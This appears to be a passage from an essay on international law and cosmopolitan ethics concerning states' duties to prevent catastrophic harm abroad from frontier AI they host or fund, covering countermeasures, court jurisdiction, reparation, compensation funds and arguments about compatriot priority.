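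The Supreme Court's other main reason does not apply so easily to AI. The world can emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide before warming becomes dangerous, and the judges reasoned that every cut leaves more of that budget, so "no reduction is negligible". AI has no such budget. If a government withdraws its money from a developer and another buyer replaces all of it, the danger may stay the same. If the work moves to a less careful developer, the danger could increase, whereas moving a factory abroad does not make each tonne of its emissions more harmful.

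The judgment also rests on the human rights of Dutch residents, so it does not establish that the Netherlands owed the same duty to people in Kenya. The judges could take the 25 per cent figure from years of climate science and negotiations, while states have never agreed on what each should do about AI. For a funding state, "its part" would probably mean attaching the safety conditions it can to its money and declining to pay for weaker safeguards, rather than cutting its purchases by a percentage.

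## Reparation, liability and enforcement

Urgenda could win an order before the harm happened because Dutch courts have power over the Dutch government. A state exposed to AI risk from abroad can make similar demands under international law, but it will rarely find a court able to hear them. It would normally direct these demands at the host state, because a foreign customer is responsible for little beyond what it orders and how it uses the product.

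### Demands before any harm

A state must stop a continuing breach and, if circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not repeat it. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the complaining state first gives notice of its claim and can specify what it wants done. Kenya might ask the United States to test every frontier model for biological dangers, including military models, and to tell other governments what the tests cover.

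In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that a state may have to revoke laws or administrative measures to stop a breach, even before any harm occurs. For example, the host state might have to repeal a regulation that exempted military models from safety tests.

The United States could reply that it has not yet breached any obligation. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. The Court applied that rule in its 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, holding that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide. If the same rule applied to AI, a host state could neglect all testing for years without being in breach until people died.

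The climate opinion, by contrast, gives failing to regulate emissions and failing to assess a project's impact as examples of wrongful acts in themselves. Kenya would therefore do better to complain about a missing test or notice, which it can point to now, than about a general failure to prevent catastrophe.

If consultations fail and the states cannot agree within six months on how to settle the dispute, the Commission's separate articles on hazardous activities let either state insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. Pemmaraju recalls that many members of the International Law Commission opposed compulsory dispute settlement but generally agreed on compulsory fact-finding, because these disputes would inevitably depend on evidence about the risk. This is a modest step, since the findings would not bind anyone, but Kenya could learn more from a few independent experts with access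 to the American test results than from years of diplomatic letters.

### Countermeasures

An exposed state can refuse to buy a developer's models, or ban them from its market, unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. A *countermeasure* goes further because the injured state suspends an obligation it owes to the state at fault, to induce that state to comply with the law.

Suppose South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory used in AI chips, concludes that the United States is breaching its duty of prevention. It responds by blocking exports of memory to American data centres, which a trade agreement forbids. To justify this as a countermeasure, South Korea must first have called on the United States to comply, announced the measure and offered to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be reversible as far as possible, and South Korea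 must lift it once the United States complies. Countermeasures cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights, so South Korea could not bomb a data centre, even if the model inside were dangerous.

A countermeasure must also be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Before a catastrophe, the injury may be only a failure to give notice and a higher risk, which would hardly justify cutting off an industry's supplies. A state that takes countermeasures and turns out to be wrong about the breach has itself broken the law, which is a serious risk while lawyers still dispute whether the duty covers AI. Countermeasures are also of little use to Kenya, because American developers could get almost everything Kenya supplies from other sources.

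### Finding a court

The International Court of Justice can decide a case between two states only if both have consented. They can consent through a general declaration, a clause in a treaty, or an agreement to submit a single dispute. The United States made a general declaration in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985, after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about the contras. The People's Republic of China rejected the previous government's declaration in 1972 and has never made its own. No AI treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over either country, so a state such as Kenya cannot take one of them to the Court over frontier AI unless that country agrees.

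Britain accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with exceptions. One excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, which rules out a suit by Kenya. Senegal, which was never a member and has also accepted the Court's jurisdiction, would have a better chance of suing Britain over a developer in London.

Senegal could then ask for *provisional measures*, which are binding orders that protect a state's rights while the case continues. It might, for example, seek an order delaying a model's release. It would have to show that the Court probably had jurisdiction, that the right it claimed was plausible, and that there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Mass death is clearly irreparable, but urgency would be harder to prove because the best evidence of what the model could do would probably be in British hands.

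Australia and New Zealand obtained such an order against France, but it did not stop France's nuclear tests. France had been exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966, and the two countries sued in 1973. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (Orford, 2025) describes their arguments. Australia argued that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, so it did not need to prove exactly how dangerous the fallout was. New Zealand quoted its prime minister's view that even the strictest precautions cannot make an inherently harmful activity acceptable.

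In June 1973 the Court told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France refused to take part in the case and went on testing that summer and the next. It then announced that it would hold no atmospheric tests after 1974. The Court held that this public promise was legally binding and ruled, by nine votes to six, that nothing remained to decide. France had meanwhile withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

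The judges therefore never ruled on Australia's argument, which would have been useful to a state that cannot measure the danger from a foreign AI model. The comparison is limited, though, because fallout had reached Australia, whereas an unreleased model has sent nothing across a border. The ruling on promises may be more helpful. If an American president publicly promised that no frontier model would be released without tests for biological dangers, and clearly meant to be bound, other states could hold the United States to it without a treaty.

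A state can also refuse to pay a judgment. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991. China, which also has a veto, could block a resolution against it in the same way.

An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice does not require the consent of the states concerned, because a majority in the General Assembly can request one over their objections. The Assembly could ask what states must do to prevent catastrophic harm abroad from AI that they host or fund. The opinion would not bind the United States or China, but it could settle whether the duty of prevention covers AI, which is the largest uncertainty in the law. It might also give smaller states more influence in negotiations. Britain at first rejected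 the Court's 2019 opinion that it should give up the Chagos Islands, then signed a treaty in 2025 to hand them to Mauritius.

Advisory opinions can be slow. The Court took almost 28 months to answer the climate request, and developers released several generations of models in that time. It can move faster, as it did in 2004, when it took seven months to give its opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. An early answer would also carry a risk for exposed states, because the judges might confine the duty of prevention to the environment, and a host state could then cite the opinion for decades.

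### A duty owed to all states

International lawyers call some duties *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes them to the international community as a whole. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice put the duty to prevent significant cross-border environmental harm in this category, because all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state can therefore complain of a breach, even if it has suffered no injury. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop and that the state at fault compensate the victims, but it cannot claim money for itself.

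If the duty is owed to everyone, no state has to prove that a missing safety test injured it in particular. This would help greatly with AI, because such proof would be difficult before a catastrophe, when it may be impossible to say which country will suffer most. Afterwards, another state might take up the claim of a country whose government had collapsed.

The reasoning does not transfer automatically, because the atmosphere is a shared resource and a population is not. Similarly, the Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) says that any state may invoke the duty, but covers only places such as the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. An exposed state could answer that all states have at least as strong an interest in human survival as in protecting those places.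 That seems right for a danger to all of humanity, but it is less persuasive for a cyberattack on one country's electricity grid, where the duty looks like an ordinary one owed to that country.

Even a duty owed to everyone does not by itself give a court jurisdiction. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the claims against the other six did not proceed. In 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three, finding that no legal dispute existed because the Marshall Islands had not made its complaint clear enough to those governments beforehand. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. Kenya should therefore send a specific written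 complaint and allow time for a reply before going to any court.

The Gambia sued Myanmar over the persecution of the Rohingya, a people with whom it has no special connection. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let the case proceed because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in compliance and the convention gave the Court jurisdiction. An AI treaty could likewise create a duty owed to all its parties and let any of them sue over a breach.

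The International Law Commission has a possible project on duties owed to all states, but only on its long-term programme, so work has not begun. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) mentions two of the questions the project would have to answer: whether an uninjured state may seek compensation on behalf of an injured one, and whether compensation remains available if the state that first complained asked only for the breach to stop.

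### What reparation could achieve after a catastrophe

A state that proves a breach caused its injury can claim full reparation, which must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act", in the words of a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów in Poland.

*Restitution* means restoring the earlier situation. After an AI-driven cyberattack, the host state might rebuild power stations or recover stolen data, but it cannot bring back the dead or recall a model that thousands of people have copied. *Compensation* covers losses that a court can express in money. *Satisfaction* is for injuries that neither can repair, and may consist of an apology or a court's declaration that the state broke the law. It would matter to the bereaved but would not provide material support.

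The amount of compensation would depend heavily on how judges valued a life. Suppose a breach led to 10 million deaths abroad. At $10 million each, roughly the figure American regulators use, the bill would be $100 trillion, about three times the annual output of the US economy. Actual awards are far smaller. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in the Congo war, although the Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. Of that $325 million, $225 million was for harm to people, including at least 10,000 deaths, so the award was at most $22,500 per death. At that rate, 10 million deaths would cost at most $225 billion, which the United States could pay.

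The Court set the Uganda figure as an overall sum within the range the evidence allowed, because the records were too poor for an exact count. Judges might do the same after an epidemic. Exposed states would then have to choose between a claim no country could pay and an award that covered very little of the loss.

Some lawyers want an upper limit on compensation. According to Orford, the International Law Commission's draft articles long ruled out compensation that would deprive a people of its means of subsistence. James Crawford, the last special rapporteur for those articles, thought such awards unlikely, and the Commission dropped the limit with the support of the United States, Britain and France. Mārtiņš Paparinskis, special rapporteur for the Commission's new project on compensation, has proposed a safeguard against "crippling" awards. Oyarzábal supported the idea in the July 2026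 debate on Paparinskis's first report, mainly because the fear of huge awards to foreign investors can deter governments from regulating in the public interest.

The argument is weaker for AI, since fear of a large award might encourage a host state to regulate its developers. But a limit on awards would protect ordinary taxpayers, many of whom had no say in the project and might be victims themselves. It would weaken deterrence only slightly, because a government already facing national bankruptcy has no more to lose from a bill ten times as large.

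Oyarzábal also wants the Commission to clarify when a state that successfully pleads necessity must still pay for the damage. Victims might then be able to claim compensation even if a court ever accepted a race with a rival as an excuse for skipping tests.

The deterrent effect is weak for developers too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion of damage. The damage averages $100 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own loss averages only $500 million a year, or 0.5 per cent of the damage. Even a perfect liability law, perfectly enforced, would give the company far too little reason to be careful.

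In the extreme case, extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim, hear it or pay, so the prospect of paying compensation cannot influence anyone's conduct. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's first special rapporteur on liability for harm across borders, warned in the 1980s that compensation must not become "a tariff for causing avoidable harm". For the worst AI risks, states could not even collect compensation, so protection depends almost entirely on the duties to test, regulate and warn.

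### The payment for Bikini

Liability is more useful for disasters that both the victims and the state at fault survive. States have sometimes paid for such disasters without admitting that they were obliged to. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was about two and a half times as powerful as the designers had expected, and fallout covered the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard. One of them died that September.

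Drumright (1954), in *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident*, reported to the secretary of state that the American embassy had tentatively suggested $150,000. Japan estimated its losses at slightly over $7 million. Only about $800,000 of that was for direct damage, and the rest was for lost profits, lower fish prices and government spending. The American ambassador regarded the problem as mainly political. By December the two sides were close to $2 million, according to Robertson (1954) in *Bikini Compensation*. He urged his superiors to accept, since Japan's new minority government faced an election and was unlikely to settle for less.

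In a note of January 1955, the United States offered Japan $2 million *ex gratia*, as a favour, and "without reference to the question of legal liability" (McCool to the Atomic Energy Commission, *Compensation to the Japanese Government*). A Japanese official tried to have the disclaimer removed, but the American embassy insisted on it. In return for the payment, Japan gave up all further claims arising from the 1954 nuclear tests. Three-quarters of the money went to the tuna industry, and the fishermen received about $5,500 each on average.

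The payment shows that a powerful state may compensate foreigners within a year, and without a court, if it values its relations with their government. It is weak evidence of a legal duty, because the United States took such care to deny one. Still, Orford notes that Emil Sandström, a Swedish member of the International Law Commission, cited the payment in 1956 as an example of how responsibility without fault might work between states.

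The people of the Marshall Islands, which the United States then administered, waited much longer. In 1986 the United States provided a $150 million fund for them. A tribunal set up to hear their claims later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which it could not pay.

### Nuclear treaties and the 2006 principles

Governments that wanted nuclear power arranged compensation before accidents happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory private insurance with a federal guarantee, because neither companies nor insurers would bear the risk alone.

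International treaties on nuclear accidents follow a similar plan. The operator of a reactor must pay for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims claim only against the operator, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Lawyers call this *channelling*, and it means victims don't have to work out which supplier caused the fault. Under the Paris Convention and its Brussels supplement, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million. The host state has agreed to add €500 million, and the member states jointly €300 million, even if they broke no rule.

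The total of €1.5 billion would come to €150 for each death in a disaster that killed 10 million people. Even a nuclear accident can cost far more than this total. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. The treaties also bind only their members. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability treaty when Chernobyl exploded, and it paid nothing to the foreign countries the fallout reached.

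The International Law Commission tried to extend the nuclear model to other dangerous activities. Under Principle 4 of the *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss*, the host state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, the state should also require an industry-wide fund. If these sources don't cover the loss, the state should ensure that more money is available. Foreign victims should have access to the same remedies in its courts as local ones.

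For AI, it is hard to decide who the operator is. The principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs. If a terrorist downloads a model and runs it at home, the operator could be the terrorist, who will not be insured. But the principles allow a state to make someone else liable, so a law could name the developer.

The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) describes the principles as non-binding and says that states have themselves accepted liability essentially only for activities in outer space. The UN General Assembly's *Principles on the allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) only "takes note" of the principles and commends them to governments. The principles cover only harm through "physical consequences", so, like the articles on prevention,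 they may not cover computer attacks.

A host state that pays nothing under the principles may still owe reparation if it failed in its duty of prevention. Neither the principles nor this duty guarantees compensation when the state has been careful and the company cannot pay. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, judges found the same gap for states that sponsor miners and suggested a trust fund to fill it.

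### A compensation scheme for AI

Tran considers whether arrangements like these could compensate people harmed by AI in other countries. The paper recommends combining liability without fault, a shared compensation fund, channelling and risk-sharing between states, but deliberately does not design an institution. It draws partly on the no-fault scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines supplied through Covax, the international vaccine programme. Claimants did not have to prove negligence, and the scheme worked even in countries with weak courts.

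A similar scheme would suit moderate harm. If an AI agent disabled a hospital in Nairobi, the patients could apply to the fund without suing a Californian company or proving exactly why the agent failed. The fund would still need a definition of an "AI incident", and Tran expects disputes about that. Channelling claims is harder than in nuclear power, where the operator is a large company with a fixed site. The business that deploys a model may be a small start-up, so it would make more sense to channel claims to the frontier developer, at least for dangers that come from the model itself.

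Tran objects to public money mainly because companies would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. The usual justification for vaccine schemes, that everyone benefits from vaccination, is weaker for a commercial chatbot. But the paper notes an exception for governments that are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it, for example through development partnerships with companies.

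That exception gives funding a clearer role than it has in present law. A government that commissioned a frontier model, or chose the operator of an AI gigafactory, could contribute to the fund in proportion to what it spent. Denmark would owe a contribution for a military model it had ordered, but not for its office subscriptions. No one would have to prove that Danish money had caused a particular injury, which would avoid most of the arguments about small shares. The levy might discourage some careful governments from funding AI, but if it were modest and predictable, it should deter them less than the threat of an open-ended lawsuit.

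The obstacles are mainly political. Tran points out that China remained outside the main nuclear liability treaties, and that rivalry between the United States and China gives each a reason to leave the costs of AI to others. A fund that neither country joined would have to rely on states that host little frontier development. Those states could still require insurance for any model sold in their markets, as the European Union might do. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards before offering cover, and any improvement would also benefit people outside Europe.

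## The cosmopolitan case against endangering outsiders

An exposed state such as Kenya has few ways to enforce a duty of prevention, and a court might decide that the duty does not cover AI. But a government can wrong people abroad without breaking any law. *Cosmopolitanism* is the view that every person has equal moral standing, whatever their citizenship. A cosmopolitan could argue about AI as follows:

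1. Every person has an equal claim that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without adequate justification.
2. Borders do not weaken that claim.
3. A state that funds dangerous AI helps to expose people abroad to such a risk.
4. The state therefore owes those people a justification they could accept, or precautions that make the risk much smaller.

This argument does not rule out all government funding of AI, since a government that pays for a model can also pay to test it thoroughly. Premise 3 depends on how much difference the money makes, which varies between payments. The other premises are moral claims that philosophers have disputed mainly in connection with world poverty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces that debate to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

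### Whether the risk to each person is serious

In *Cosmopolitanism*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge describes four commitments that cosmopolitans share. They hold that only individuals ultimately matter, so a nation matters only through its members. They count each individual in the same way, and they include every human being. They also hold that these principles bind everyone, not just a person's own government.

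Premise 1 applies these commitments to danger. Like the legal duty, it needs a threshold, and the word "serious" supplies one. Any car trip could kill a pedestrian, but pedestrians would hardly be better off if drivers had to justify every trip to them.

A catastrophe that poses a large risk to the world can still pose a small risk to each person. The hypothetical frontier model from earlier, which might kill 10 million people, would cause an expected 10,000 deaths a year. With almost 8 billion people in the world, each person's chance of dying would be little more than one in a million a year, roughly the risk of driving a couple of hundred miles.

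This is awkward for philosophers who refuse to add up different people's interests. T. M. Scanlon, for instance, holds that conduct is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person has to object on their own behalf. A woman in Nairobi whose only complaint is a one-in-a-million risk to herself has a weak objection. One reply is to consider the eventual victims. Ten million people would be dead, and each would have had the strongest possible objection. But the same reasoning seems to make ordinary driving wrong, because it is certain to kill somebody.

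A more convincing argument is that one developer's work in one year is the wrong thing to measure. Ten equally dangerous developers working for 75 years would expose a person who lived through the whole period to a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The superforecasters' median estimate, a 2.1 per cent chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, implies a risk of about 1 in 500. American environmental regulators generally regard a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 from a source of pollution as too high. By that standard, the risk from frontier AI as a whole is serious, even for someone who considers each person's risk separately.

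### Causing danger and failing to help

The best-known support for premise 2 is the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 story of a passer-by who can save a child drowning in a pond but would ruin some clothes doing so. Singer argued that if the passer-by must save the child, a rich person must also give the price of those clothes to save someone from a famine thousands of miles away.

The political theorist David Miller, in *And Who is My Neighbour?*, agrees that physical distance alone cannot matter but rejects Singer's conclusion. He argues that the passer-by is the only person who can help the child, whereas millions of people could send money for famine relief and nothing has singled out any one of them to do so.

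A state that funds a dangerous model is more like someone who took down the fence around the pond to avoid paying for repairs than like the passer-by or the donor. That person could not excuse themselves by saying that others could also rescue the child.

Philosophers call the duty not to harm people a *negative duty* and the duty to help them a *positive duty*. Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, illustrates the difference with a driver who injures a child on a country road and leaves her there. A bystander who ignores the child does wrong, but the driver does worse. The driver's conduct would be no less wrong if the accident happened far from the driver's home, to a child of another nationality and religion. Pogge concludes that distance weakens positive duties but not negative ones.

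Pogge therefore allows people to favor their own people in some matters. Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, discusses a ranking in which not harming anyone comes before helping people, from relatives first to foreigners last.

Premise 2 thus requires much less than Singer did. Debra Satz, discussing Pogge for the Carnegie Council, observes that combining a strong duty not to harm others with a weak duty to help them is a typically libertarian position. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* similarly points out that people who think rich countries owe the foreign poor almost no help still accept that rich countries must not harm them.

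Pogge's own use of the principle is far more controversial. He argues that rich countries harm the poor by imposing unfair trade rules and by letting dictators sell their countries' resources and borrow in the countries' names. Critics can object that nobody knows how the poor would have fared under other rules, so there is no baseline for saying they are worse off. Pogge accepts that no such comparison works and instead calls the present order harmful because it is unjust. The case against funding dangerous AI does not need to define harm by injustice, because one can estimate, if only roughly, the danger to Kenyans with and without a government's funding for a model.

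Steinhoff (2012) objects in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor* that Pogge too quickly holds citizens responsible for what their states do. That objection also has little force here, because the duty belongs to the government that signs the contract. An American taxpayer who opposed the contract has not necessarily wronged anyone.

Host states raise a more serious difficulty. A government that pays for a dangerous model helps create the danger, while one that only hosts the developer fails to stop a private company. If states had only negative duties, meaning duties not to cause harm, the United States might owe Kenya more as OpenAI's customer than as the country that hosts OpenAI. International law places the greater duty on the host, which seems right because only the host can shut the developer down.

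The philosopher Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) offers a better division. Shue argued that every basic right creates duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to help those who have already lost it. A funder's duty is mainly to avoid endangering people, and a host's is mainly to protect them. Miller's reasoning about the pond supports the duty to protect, since the host state, like the passer-by, is the one in a position to act.

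In his 1981 article "Exporting Hazards", Shue applied the duty not to harm others to companies that cut costs by moving hazardous production to poor countries, where the law did not require them to protect workers and neighbours. The companies usually argued that the jobs did more good than the hazards did harm. Shue replied that a company is not entitled to save money by methods that damage people's health, even if those people also gain something from its presence.

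The closest parallel in AI is a government that skips a test to save money or time. A cheap model might help a Kenyan hospital, but that would not justify skipping an affordable test for biological dangers. The comparison is weaker if no affordable precaution exists. The companies Shue describes also exposed workers to hazards that regularly made people ill, whereas a frontier model will probably never cause a catastrophe.

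Governments had begun to accept a limited version of Shue's concern by the time he wrote or soon after. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that half a dozen American laws required importing governments to be notified of, or to expressly consent to, exports of products restricted at home. These laws gave foreign governments information and some choice, but did not make the products safer.

### What putting citizens first allows

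Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. In 1979 Charles Beitz argued that the people choosing should not know their country either, because trade and investment already tie countries together. In *Global Justice, Power and the Logic of Capitalism*, Nielsen names Beitz and Shue as leading opponents of confining justice within borders.

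Beitz wrote about the distribution of wealth, but his method also applies to danger. Someone who might be born anywhere has about a 96 per cent chance of living outside the United States. That person would not choose a rule that let the American government count deaths abroad less than deaths at home.

Many people reject Beitz's starting point because they believe in *compatriot priority*, the view that a state may or must give extra weight to its own citizens. Few people deny it altogether. Denmark pays for schools in Aarhus and not in Mombasa, and hardly anyone thinks it should divide the money equally between them. But a state can help its citizens first without exposing foreigners to danger, so defenders of compatriot priority may accept premise 2.

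In *The Limits of National Partiality*, McMahan suggests that there is most room for favouritism in giving benefits, less in preventing harm and least in causing it. Parents may buy their child an expensive present even when the money would do more good for poorer children, and they may save their own child rather than two strangers, but they may not kill an innocent child to obtain organs for their own two children. McMahan adds that favouritism is probably more restricted between compatriots, whose ties are weaker than those of a family. The organ example involves deliberate killing, though, and a government that funds AI does not want anyone to die. The example therefore leaves some doubt about whether favouritism is as restricted when the harm is only a side effect.

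In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Robert Goodin (1988) points out that states often have to treat foreigners better than citizens. A government may conscript its citizens but not foreigners living abroad. It may let factory fumes damage its own people's property, but not property across the border. It may also limit what the operator of a nuclear reactor owes for an accident. The American limit was then $560 million, but it would not have bound Canada if a reactor in Detroit had melted down.

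One explanation is that citizens belong to something like a club and accept burdens in return for its benefits. Foreigners get none of the benefits, so the club may not impose its burdens on them. Goodin rejects this because a club would expel members who received more than they contributed, and states rightly do not expel severely disabled citizens.

He prefers to compare a government with a lifeguard. Everyone on a crowded beach has some duty to save a drowning swimmer, but if they all jumped in they would get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint one person as lifeguard. In the same way, everyone has duties to everyone else, and borders assign each government a particular group to look after. American officials may put Americans first because Kenyans have their own officials to look after them.

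Leaving each state to protect its own people is fair only if every government can do so. Goodin holds that when people's own state is unwilling or unable to protect them, responsibility falls back on all the others. Kenya, for example, can vaccinate its people but cannot inspect an AI laboratory in San Francisco. Most governments are in the same position with catastrophic risk from AI, so the usual reason for leaving foreigners to their own state does not apply.

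Goodin's examples are weaker evidence than his comparison with a lifeguard. He took customary international law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, and his example of the fumes restates the rule in *Trail Smelter*, so it cannot give that rule independent moral support.

Miller is a firmer critic of cosmopolitanism than Goodin. He believes that nations are real communities, that membership in them creates special obligations, and that nobody has a duty to create a worldwide welfare state. Yet he also says that people have some duties to everyone, mainly not to kill, injure, exploit or otherwise harm them, and that the world would be very different if governments took these duties seriously. He also accepts a duty, taken from Cicero, to benefit others when doing so means giving up almost nothing. Sharing a method for detecting AI-designed viruses would usually fall under this duty.

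In 2005 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the full demands of social justice apply only among people who live under the same government, because that government coerces them and claims to act in their name. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) explains that on such a view economic and social rights apply only within states, while human rights apply to everyone. Americans may therefore owe Kenyans no share of American pensions or health care, but they must still respect Kenyans' right to life.

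Pogge objects that under Nagel's theory, a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by not claiming to rule in the people's name. The right to life does not depend on sharing a government, so it holds whether or not Pogge is right.

Rawls rejected Beitz's extension of his theory. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined representatives of peoples, rather than of individuals, agreeing on rules for their relations. The rules include respect for human rights and a duty to help very poor societies govern themselves decently. As Pogge emphasises in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, they do not limit inequality between countries. Under these rules, a rich country may keep the profits of AI.

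Rawls's representatives would be much less likely to let each country put the others at risk of mass death, because each representative wants their own society to survive and none knows how powerful that society is. Pogge objects that Rawls includes only peoples with liberal or "decent" governments in this agreement, which leaves out people who live under dictators. The requirement to respect human rights protects them to some extent, but they would have no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable, even though a virus would kill them too.

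Governments sometimes discount harm to foreigners. During President Trump's first term, federal agencies counted mainly the damage inside the United States when they estimated the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Earlier estimates had counted damage everywhere and were about seven times as high. This seems to be evidence only of what governments do when the victims cannot vote, since none of the philosophers discussed here offers an argument for extending compatriot priority to cases of causing harm.

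### A dam above the border

Helping citizens is harder to separate from endangering outsiders when one project does both. Suppose floods kill an average of 100 people a year in a mountainous country. The government can prevent the floods by building a dam, but each year the dam would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting and killing 50,000 people in a valley across the border, an average of five deaths a year.

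A flat ban on endangering foreigners seems too strict, because it would forbid the dam even though the dam would save 100 lives a year. Even Pogge allows that the duty not to harm foreigners might weaken if harming them were necessary to save ourselves from a comparable fate. But the complaint of the people in the valley is not trivial, since each of them would run a yearly risk close to an average American's chance of dying on the roads and would get no protection in return.

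Now suppose a second spillway would cost $20 million and cut the chance of a burst to 1 in 100,000. This would prevent an average of 4.5 deaths a year across the border. The government would rather spend the money on a clinic that would save ten of its own citizens a year.

If the danger were natural, compatriot priority would probably allow the government to choose the clinic. An earthquake in 1911 blocked a river in what is now Tajikistan and created Lake Sarez, which could flood several countries if the barrier failed. Tajikistan did not make the barrier, so strengthening it to protect people in Afghanistan would be helping them. In the invented case, the government built the dam. The spillway is part of the cost of building a dam without endangering others unnecessarily, so the government should include it when deciding whether it can afford the dam.

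The difference between helping and endangering is clearest in the choice of site. Suppose the government could build an equally good dam in another valley, where a burst would kill 50,000 of its own citizens instead. If states may favour citizens even when deciding whom to endanger, the government should choose the dam that threatens foreigners. That looks indefensible, because the dam protects the citizens. If the risks and costs are the same, it is fairer for those who benefit to bear the danger.

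A dam collapse in Laos shows how a state can become involved in harm abroad through a project it funds. In July 2018 part of a hydroelectric project collapsed, killing dozens of people and sending water into Cambodia, where thousands had to leave their homes. South Korea's government had lent Laos money for its share of the project, and Thailand was to buy most of the electricity. Nobody would expect a Thai household to have inspected the dam, but a government deciding whether to lend money for it could reasonably ask an engineer what would happen to the people downstream.

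A defence ministry that commissions an AI model to find weaknesses in its country's power grid is in much the same position as the builder of the dam. The model might prevent deadly blackouts at home, but someone who stole it could use it to attack hospitals abroad. Protecting citizens may justify building the model, but it does not justify taking money meant for securing the model against theft and spending it on extra features for the ministry.

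### Where cosmopolitans disagree

Cosmopolitans who count everyone equally can still disagree about what that requires. Utilitarians such as Singer add up benefits and harms and favour whatever produces the best total. Other cosmopolitans start from rights that limit what anyone may do to a person, even for a better total. In *Types of Intuition*, published in the London Review of Books, Nagel describes such a limit as "a constraint that precedes cost-benefit calculations".

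In the invented example below, a government funds a model that speeds up medical research and also adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

| | Lives saved a year | Deaths a year, on average | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 48,000 | 2,000 | 46,000 saved |
| Everyone else | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 lost |
| World | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 saved |

A cosmopolitan who sums welfare would support the funding because the world gains 40,000 lives a year. A nationalist in a rich country would also support it, for a different reason. A cosmopolitan who starts from rights would object that people outside the rich countries face most of the danger so that others can have the medicine, and that saving some people does not make the deaths of others acceptable.

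The disagreement would nearly disappear if the medicine reached everyone. If each Kenyan's chance of being saved by the research were much greater than their chance of being killed by the model, a defender of rights could accept the project for the same reason parents accept a vaccine with rare side effects. Someone who sums welfare would not care how the benefits were distributed, as long as the total stayed the same.

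They also disagree about the spillway. The clinic saves ten people and the spillway 4.5, so the utilitarian chooses the clinic and agrees with the government that puts its citizens first. This is surprising, because utilitarianism gives borders no weight. It suggests that equal concern for everyone protects outsiders less reliably than a right not to be endangered does.

However, a utilitarian has good reason not to let officials do this arithmetic case by case. Governments are likely to exaggerate the benefits of projects they want and to underestimate dangers to people who cannot complain. Pogge notes that people often achieve a goal better by aiming at something else. Defence lawyers, for example, help courts convict only the guilty by trying to get their clients acquitted. Similarly, a firm rule against endangering outsiders without strong precautions might save more lives than an instruction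 to save as many as possible.

Both kinds of cosmopolitan would also reject the funding in the table if the government could make it much safer while giving up little of its benefit. Suppose a month of tests would delay the medicine, causing 1,000 deaths, but would prevent 5,000 deaths on average. The utilitarian would require the tests because they save 4,000 lives, and the defender of rights would require them because nobody could justify the extra danger to the people exposed to it. They would still disagree about tests that caused more deaths than they prevented. Few governments have examined either number carefully enough to know whether testing would save lives overall.

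### People not yet born

A catastrophe would also affect people who do not exist yet. If it destroyed health care and food supplies, children born afterwards would grow up in misery, and if it caused extinction, no more children would be born.

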